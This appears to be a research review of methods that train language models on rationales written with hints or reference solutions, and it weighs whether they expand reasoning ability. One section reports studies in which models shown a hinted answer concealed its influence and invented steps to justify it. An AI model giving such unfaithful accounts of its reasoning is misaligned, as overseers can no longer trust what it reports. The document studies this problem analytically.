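Probabilistic anchoring can't by itself distinguish a leaked answer from a good derivation. In the GSM8K problem about Tina's wages, a rationale that correctly works out her normal pay and overtime makes 990 almost certain, but so does one that merely asserts that she earns 990, so both would score close to the maximum. In STaR, most rationales that pass the answer check would score high for the same reason.

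Peng and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning should help predict the answer, and treat only a disproportionately high score as a sign of leakage. They set no threshold, but compare their methods with rationales written without the response. That baseline makes sense for chat, where a question has many good responses and independent reasoning wouldn't be expected to predict one particular wording. It works much less well for a math problem with a single correct answer, because good independent reasoning would also predict that answer.

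A low score is equally ambiguous, since a rationale with no useful content would also get one. To rule this out, Peng and colleagues had a model check whether each rationale still addressed the right request and led to the right kind of response. Rationales from SSR passed in 98.9% of cases and those from the neutral prompt in 99.6%. This shows that the rationales stayed on topic, but not that each step followed from the one before.

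Timing might help to tell the two cases apart. In a real derivation of Tina's pay, 990 should become predictable only near the end, whereas a leaked answer could be predictable from the start. Peng and colleagues measured how much each part of a rationale revealed about the response. SSR rationales revealed about twice as much as neutral ones after the first tenth of the text, but less by the end. An early plan can legitimately narrow down the response, so this pattern doesn't prove leakage.

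Trajectory anchoring has a similar weakness. Even an ideal hint, which would steer the model only toward correct reasoning it could already produce, would reduce uncertainty at points where some continuations lead to the right answer and others don't. A positive score therefore shows that the answer influenced the writing but doesn't establish that the reasoning is bad. Someone still has to check the steps to find false positives.

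### Does training on such rationales make stated reasoning less faithful?

A rationale is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Zelikman and colleagues warn that a model could choose an answer immediately and then write a justification that makes a biased choice look unbiased. Training on hinted rationales could plausibly encourage this. If the written steps don't lead to the answer, the model being trained can reproduce the example only by working out the answer in a way the text doesn't show.

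No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 tests this directly, but there is evidence on related questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes tests in which researchers put an answer in the prompt and asked models to justify their choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint's influence about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model given the hint "the answer is 4" invented arithmetic for a trigonometry problem to arrive at 4. These results show that models rationalize answers they can see and often conceal doing so, but the tests did not examine what happens to a model that trains on the resulting text.

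*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) examines how training on rationales affects models that judge whether images are persuasive. Training on a teacher model's rationales made the students' own rationales more consistent with their decisions and better grounded in the image. But the untrained models scored highest on a third measure, the sensitivity between rationale and decision. In samples of the training data, the rationales agreed with the decision at least 98% of the time but were grounded in the image only 80% to 86% of the time. It is unclear whether the teacher saw the correct answers, so the study can't show what a hint would do.

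Training can also make reasoning more faithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithfulness as information about the answer passing through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the prompt to the answer. Its training methods improved measures of faithfulness on several tasks, including arithmetic with hints, and made shortcuts more visible in the text. By this definition, a faithful rationale should contain information that predicts the answer, but under probabilistic anchoring, such information is a warning sign.

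A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems and answers, one with hinted rationales and the other with unhinted ones. Researchers could then alter a step in each model's reasoning on new problems and see whether the final answer changes. If the model trained on hinted rationales kept its original answer more often, that would suggest its stated reasoning has less influence on its answers.

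## Whether training on hinted reasoning lets a model solve new problems unaided

By 2026, several groups had trained models with hints and then tested them without hints on problems outside the training set. Most groups got somewhat higher accuracy than with reinforcement learning alone. But many of the hints drew on complete worked solutions, which give a model much more to learn from than the bare answer that STaR supplied. Gains from such hints are therefore weak evidence about how much a model can learn from the answer alone.

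### What the hints contain

STaR and EvoCoT give the model only the correct answer as a hint. *ExPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) does the same within reinforcement learning. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents NuRL, a method in which the model explains why the answer is correct and then condenses the explanation into an abstract hint that names the knowledge the problem requires but not the answer.

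The model writes this hint from the question and the answer, so the hint can't contain more outside information than the answer does. An AIME answer is one of 1,000 whole numbers, so it contains at most about 10 bits. A loop without hints uses the same information when it checks answers. An answer-based hint may help the model find a solution much faster, but it adds no mathematics from outside the model.

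A reference solution may contain a construction or an intermediate result that the model would hardly ever find on its own. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the beginning of such a solution. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reveals more of the solution after each failure, while *ADHint* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) takes the beginning from a teacher model's reasoning instead. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses the complete reference reasoning in a method called on-policy self-distillation.

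Other methods condense the whole solution into a shorter hint. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiLL, which trains a second model to write the hint. *Steer, Don't Tell* (Wu and colleagues) introduces the Self-Steered Reasoner, in which the model being trained writes its own hint. These hints can look as abstract as NuRL's, but they pass on information from the solution.

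### Training on hints made from the answer

ExPO is the closest successor to STaR. The model writes a rationale with the correct answer in its prompt, and the rationale then serves as the positive example that reinforcement learning lacks on a hard problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that a good example should already be fairly probable without the hint. If training takes a small step of size α along an example's gradient g, expected accuracy J changes by about

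ΔJ ≈ α · ∇J · g

The amount a correct solution itself contributes to this change is proportional to the probability that the model would write it without a hint. A solution the model would almost never write therefore contributes almost nothing in one step. Zhou and colleagues find that rationales written from the answer are more probable than expert solutions, and prefer them for that reason.

The argument explains efficient sharpening better than expansion, because it favors solutions the model could already produce. It also treats the effect of training on one example as negligible for other problems, although accuracy on new problems depends entirely on that effect. In practice, small effects can add up over many training steps, and Zhou and colleagues report that on the hardest level of MATH, ExPO beat methods trained on expert demonstrations. Their comparison of ExPO with GRPO on MATH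 used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model.

NuRL trains a model with ordinary GRPO until progress stops. After that, whenever all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model makes eight more, seven of them with a hint in the prompt. At test time the prompt contains only the question. Chen and colleagues compared NuRL with GRPO run for the same number of steps, averaging accuracy over six tests in mathematics, science and other subjects. NuRL scored 37.5% and GRPO 35.9% with Llama-3.2-3B, 44.4% and 42.6% with OctoThinker-3B, and 80.1% and 79.3% with Qwen3-4B. GRPO made 16 attempts at every problem, at least as many as NuRL, so extra sampling does not explain NuRL's higher scores.

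The gain from NuRL depended on limiting hints to late in training and to problems the model had failed. On MATH 500, Llama scored 56.9% with GRPO, which used no hints, and 58.0% with NuRL. It scored 56.1% when it received hints on failed problems from the start of training, and 53.1% when it received them late but on every problem.

Chen and colleagues compared four hints derived from the answer. The abstract hint worked best, followed by the first quarter of a solution the model had written from the answer. An explanation of why the answer is correct came third. Putting the answer itself in the prompt did the most harm, because the model learned to copy it.

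That last result doesn't carry over to STaR, which removes the answer from the prompt before training. The explanations are closer to STaR's, because that variant, much like STaR, replaces a failed attempt with a rationale written from the known answer. Some of these rationales mentioned the given answer outright.

### Steering a model away from its mistakes

Wu and colleagues applied the Self-Steered Reasoner to the 197 problems that Qwen3-8B still failed in all 64 attempts after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For each problem, the model summarises a failed attempt, compares the summary with the reference solution, and writes a "steer", which diagnoses the mistake and gives a direction for correcting it. The same model screens the steer for leaked results, and a program checks that the final answer doesn't appear in it.

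Next, the method measures how much the steer changes the model's prediction of the next token at every position in the failed attempt. It picks one of the ten positions with the largest change, keeps the text up to that point, and has the model rewrite the rest with the steer in its prompt.

With 16 rewrites per problem, 68.6% of the rewrites reached the correct answer, and the model solved 93% of the problems at least once. Unaided, it solved only one of the 197 problems in 128 attempts. But the average rewrite contained about 25 phrases such as "according to the hint" or "reference answer", so a model trained on this text would learn to cite a hint even when none was given.

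To prevent this, Wu and colleagues let the unhinted model decide which tokens are allowed. Let c be the problem and the text so far, p(v | c) the probability of the next token v without the steer, and q(v | c) its probability with the steer. The method samples from

q̂(v | c) = q(v | c) · 1[p(v | c) > δ] / Σ_u q(u | c) · 1[p(u | c) > δ]

The term 1[...] is 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold δ is 2%, so the model may use only tokens within its own token-level support. Wu and colleagues call this a projection because it is the closest distribution to q that uses only the allowed tokens, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

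Suppose four tokens could come next. Without the steer, their probabilities are 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%. With it, they are 5%, 20%, 15% and 60%. The projection removes the fourth token, the most likely one under the steer, because the unhinted model gives it only 1%. It then rescales the other three to 12.5%, 50% and 37.5%. The steer still changes which token is most likely, but only from the first to the second, which already had a 25% chance without it.

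Under this restriction, only 5.7% of the rewrites were correct, and the model solved 63 of the 197 problems at least once. Much of the steer's benefit had therefore depended on tokens to which the unhinted model gave a low probability. The telltale phrases fell to 0.02 per rewrite. This drop is partly automatic, because without a hint the model seldom gives the word "hint" a probability above 2%.

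The anchoring measures, which track how much the text depends on the hidden solution, also fell, though one of them is misleading here. Lexical anchoring dropped from 76% to 42%, but Wu and colleagues computed it against the final answer, so a correct solution scores high whatever its reasoning, and a method that produces fewer correct solutions gets a lower average. On the 60 problems that the model solved both with and without the restriction, lexical anchoring was almost the same, at 85.0% and 84.5%. Probabilistic anchoring is better evidence because it is computed against the full reference solution. On those same problems, it fell from 8.4% to 5.6%.

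The choice of 2% is a compromise. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues had the model write one solution to each problem from the beginning, guided by the reference solution with its final answer removed:

| Threshold δ | Problems solved, out of 197 | Telltale phrases per attempt | Probabilistic anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 0.04 | 4.8% |
| 2% | 31 | 0.16 | 5.4% |
| 1% | 46 | 0.33 | 6.1% |
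| 0.1% | 119 | 2.0 | 14.0% |

### Repairing an attempt several times

A corrected solution may still contain another mistake further on. The full method therefore treats a failed rewrite as a new failed attempt, diagnosing it and choosing a new point of intervention. It starts from 16 failed attempts per problem and repairs each up to four times, for at most 64 rewrites. The number of solved problems grew from 60 after the first round to 104, 117 and finally 147, or 74.6% of the set. When Wu and colleagues instead repaired 64 different attempts once each, the model solved 102. In both cases, the count of 64 rewrites excludes the text that the model writes to summarise its attempts and produce the steers.

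They also tested versions of the method with parts changed or removed, using 16 rewrites per problem. The full method solved 60 problems. Choosing the point of intervention at random reduced this to 38, and replacing the steer with the reference solution, with its answer removed, reduced it to 27. The model solved only 7 when it had the steer but not the beginning of the failed attempt.

Keeping that beginning doesn't always seem to help, though. In the threshold test, the model solved 31 problems in a single attempt from scratch when given the reference solution without its answer, compared with 27 in 16 attempts when it also had to continue from a failed beginning. Perhaps a flawed beginning is useful only when the model also has information about what is wrong with it.

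The 147 solutions come from a search guided by the reference solution, before any training. Nearly every rewritten token passes the 2% threshold, but the whole solution can still be too unlikely to sample without the steer. Whether the model has learned anything depends on what it can do after training on these solutions, with no steer in its prompt.

### Accuracy after training on the repairs

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on four correct solutions per recovered problem, leaving out the steer, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They compared the result with continued RLVR and several other methods on three recent school mathematics competitions: AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. They ran the same comparison on Qwen3-4B, which had left 628 problems unsolved. The table gives average accuracy without hints over the three competitions.

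| Method | Qwen3-8B | Change from RLVR | Qwen3-4B | Change from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued RLVR | 61.9% | – | 52.2% | – |
| Solutions written with the reference solution in the prompt | 62.0% | +0.1 | 47.7% | −4.5 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 64.1% | +2.2 | 53.0% | +0.8 |
| Self-Steered Reasoner | 66.8% | +4.9 | 57.4% | +5.2 |

The second row resembles STaR, except that the hint is the whole reference solution. Wu and colleagues call this baseline "answer-conditioned", which could suggest that the hint is only the final answer, as in STaR. For the 8B model, the baseline produced correct solutions to all 197 problems, but training on them led to almost no improvement. Correct solutions to hard problems are evidently not enough if the model could write them only because it saw the reference.

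On-policy self-distillation trains a model on its own attempts instead of having it copy whole solutions. The model attempts a problem from the question alone. A second copy, with the reference reasoning in its prompt, then computes next-token probabilities at each point in that attempt. Training moves the first copy's probabilities toward the second's, so even a failed attempt provides a signal at every token. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports that this takes fewer tokens than reinforcement learning. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the method had the second-highest peak accuracy, behind the Self-Steered Reasoner, but its accuracy on the 8B model soon declined with longer training.

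The gains in the last row are less certain than they look. The three competitions have only about 90 problems in total, so 4.9 points is four or five problems. Wu and colleagues also report, for each method, the checkpoint that scored highest on these same problems, which inflates every score. Their paper is a preprint.

The comparison also does not show that the projection caused the gain, because the two kinds of training data differ in the diagnosis, the repeated repairs and the choice of problems as well. The 8B model trained on solutions to only the 147 problems that the Self-Steered Reasoner had recovered, whereas the baseline also included the 50 that the Reasoner had failed to recover. Training on steered rewrites without the projection would have isolated its effect, but the comparison does not include such a run.

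### Showing the beginning of a solution

POPE leaves the model to find most of the solution. Qu and colleagues selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct almost never solved, even in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on each problem both alone and followed by the first part of a human or other trusted solution. The model learns only from its own continuations, not from the text of that solution.

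This can help even when the beginning is missing because, as Qu and colleagues point out, reasoning models often reconsider earlier steps, including those they were given. In doing so, the model writes out intermediate results that it could also reach by itself. Once it has learned to continue from such a result, it only has to get that far in an unaided attempt.

Easier problems could not replace the hints. When Qu and colleagues mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones, the model progressed faster on the hard ones at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone. They attribute this to ray interference, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards. Repeated self-training is worthwhile because learning transfers from easy problems to hard ones, but that transfer did not occur in this experiment.

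RGPO adjusts the length of the hint to each problem. It divides the reference solution into equal parts, reveals one more after a round in which every unhinted attempt failed, and takes one away after a success. The hinted prompt also contains an earlier attempt and its score. If a hinted solution scores higher than every unhinted attempt, the model trains on it with the hint removed, as in STaR. Phan and colleagues add this training objective, with a small weight, to ordinary reinforcement learning on the unhinted attempts.

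Hints can make a model much more likely to find a correct solution. Suppose an unhinted attempt succeeds once in 10,000 times and a hinted one succeeds 20% of the time. Four attempts of each kind then have a 59% chance of producing at least one correct solution, compared with 0.08% for eight unhinted attempts.

Phan and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation where each problem is a short series of decisions. Hard problems contain four decisions on which the model initially has no preference for the right choice. Ordinary GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on new easy problems and 0.0% on new hard ones. RGPO reached 99.5% on the hard ones, although it accepted an average of only 7.4 hinted solutions per run. When training always showed the full solution, including the answer, accuracy without the solution fell to 1%, which is chance level.

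Those few examples were enough because the same types of decision recur in different problems. Chen, He and Zhao found unlearnable problems, which suggests that real problems may have less in common. The simulation shows that hints can teach a missing skill when many problems share it, but it doesn't show how often they do.

Without hints, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 26.8% on real mathematics tests after RGPO, compared with 19.7% after GRPO and 21.8% after the best other method that used outside guidance. The hinted prompts in training also included earlier attempts and scores, which may have contributed to the gain too.

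Something similar to the collapse to chance happened in real training when Zhang and colleagues tried a version of ADHint that pooled hinted and unhinted attempts to calculate rewards relative to the group. The hinted attempts succeeded more often and dominated the updates. Their average reward kept rising, while that of the unhinted attempts collapsed. The full method corrects for this difference in difficulty. It brought Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also reads images, to 58.6% on six tests, compared with 56.5% for GRPO. Two older hint methods scored below GRPO, at 43.7% and 51.8%, which suggests that hints can do more harm than good.

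### Scoring hints by how well they transfer

HiLL tries to predict which hints will help once they are gone. After a group of failed attempts, a hint writer based on Qwen3-4B reads the question, one of the attempts and the reference solution, and proposes four hints. The model in training then tries the problem with each. Xia and colleagues measure how much a correct solution s depends on hint h by comparing its probability with and without the hint:

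ρ(s) = log π(s | x, h) − log π(s | x)

They call this hint reliance. If p_h is the success rate with the hint, and ρ̄ is the average reliance of the correct solutions, the success rate p without the hint satisfies

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ̄)

For example, if the model succeeds half the time with a hint and the average reliance is 3, it must already succeed at least 2.5% of the time without one. At that rate, 64 unhinted attempts would find a solution about 80% of the time. The bound applies to the model before it trains on the hinted solutions. So when the bound guarantees that a hint is transferable, the model can already solve the problem in a moderate number of attempts, and the hint mainly saves sampling.

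In practice, Xia and colleagues divide the reliance by the length of the solution, which makes the criterion much looser. A 1,000-token solution with a reliance of 0.02 per token has a total reliance of 20, which lowers the guaranteed success rate without the hint from 50% to about one in a billion. Yet the hint would keep 94% of its reward. The practical method can therefore favor hints for problems far outside the model's empirical support, where the formula no longer guarantees any transfer.

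Scoring hints for transfer improved the results. On six mathematics tests taken without hints, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.2% with this scoring, 42.7% when the hint writer earned rewards only for producing a mixture of successes and failures, and 41.1% with GRPO. For Llama-3.2-3B, the averages were 24.6%, 23.7% and 21.9%. Each training step took 2.6 times as long as with GRPO for Qwen and 3.8 times as long for Llama. Some of the gain may come from the knowledge of the hint writer, which is a separate model.

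The score also made the hints shorter and less explicit, but it didn't always keep the answer out of them. One problem is to find the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14. The correct answer is 25, and the hint that Xia and colleagues present as an example of conceptual guidance includes a result just above 25.

### Expansion or cheaper search?

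The results of HiLL and RGPO on real problems are single-attempt accuracies, which can't distinguish expansion from sharpening. For the other methods, the table shows how pass@k, measured without hints, changed on problems outside the training set. The first three rows compare the trained model with the base model, and the other rows compare it with the result of continued RLVR.

| Method | Source of the hint | Model and test | k | Change in pass@k |
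|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuRL | answer | Llama-3.2-3B, GPQA (science) | 1,024 | 67.2% → 69.7% |
| NuRL | answer | Llama-3.2-3B, Date Understanding | 1,024 | 85.4% → 94.0% |
| POPE | beginning of a solution | Qwen3-4B, best result on AIME or HMMT 2025 | 16 | 77% → 83% |
| Reference solution in the prompt | whole solution | Qwen3-8B, three competitions | 8 | 78.9% → 79.9% |
| On-policy self-distillation | whole solution | Qwen3-8B, three competitions | 8 | 78.9% → 79.0% |
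| Self-Steered Reasoner | whole solution | Qwen3-8B, three competitions | 8 | 78.9% → 80.1% |
| Self-Steered Reasoner | whole solution | Qwen3-4B, three competitions | 8 | 66.0% → 72.6% |

NuRL is the only method here whose hints contain no outside information beyond the answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that it raises the model's upper limit, but its gain on GPQA is weak evidence for this. GPQA questions have four options, so blind guessing would solve practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. A model that solves only 67% must be repeating the same wrong answers on the rest, and it can raise its score by varying its answers more, without reasoning any better. The gain is also only five of 198 questions.

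Date Understanding is usually multiple-choice too. Before training, Llama scored 2.3% on it, far below chance, which suggests that many of its answers were in the wrong format. On MATH 500, where lucky guesses are rarer, NuRL did not raise pass@1,024, though the base model's 96.4% left little room to improve. These results are compatible with the idea that training with answer-based hints lets a model solve new problems unaided, but they don't establish it.

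POPE provides stronger evidence from the hard problems in its training set. After training, the model solved 10% more of them within 16 unhinted attempts than it did with standard reinforcement learning. Before training, it had almost never solved these problems in 128 attempts, so this counts as expanding what it can solve in that many attempts. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement carries over to new problems, and the hints came from worked solutions. The rise in pass@16 on new problems is weaker evidence, because RLVR without hints can also beat the base model on pass@k when k is small.

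The Self-Steered Reasoner has the largest gain over a comparison that also used reinforcement learning. For the 4B model, pass@8 rose by 6.6 points, or about six problems. For the 8B model, the rise was about one problem, hardly more than after training on solutions written with the reference in view. The 4B model trained on repaired solutions to 590 problems and the 8B model on only 147, which may explain the difference. With k = 8, a problem that the comparison model solves once in 50 attempts will usually count as unsolved, so much of this gain could still come from solving such problems more often rather than from solving new ones.
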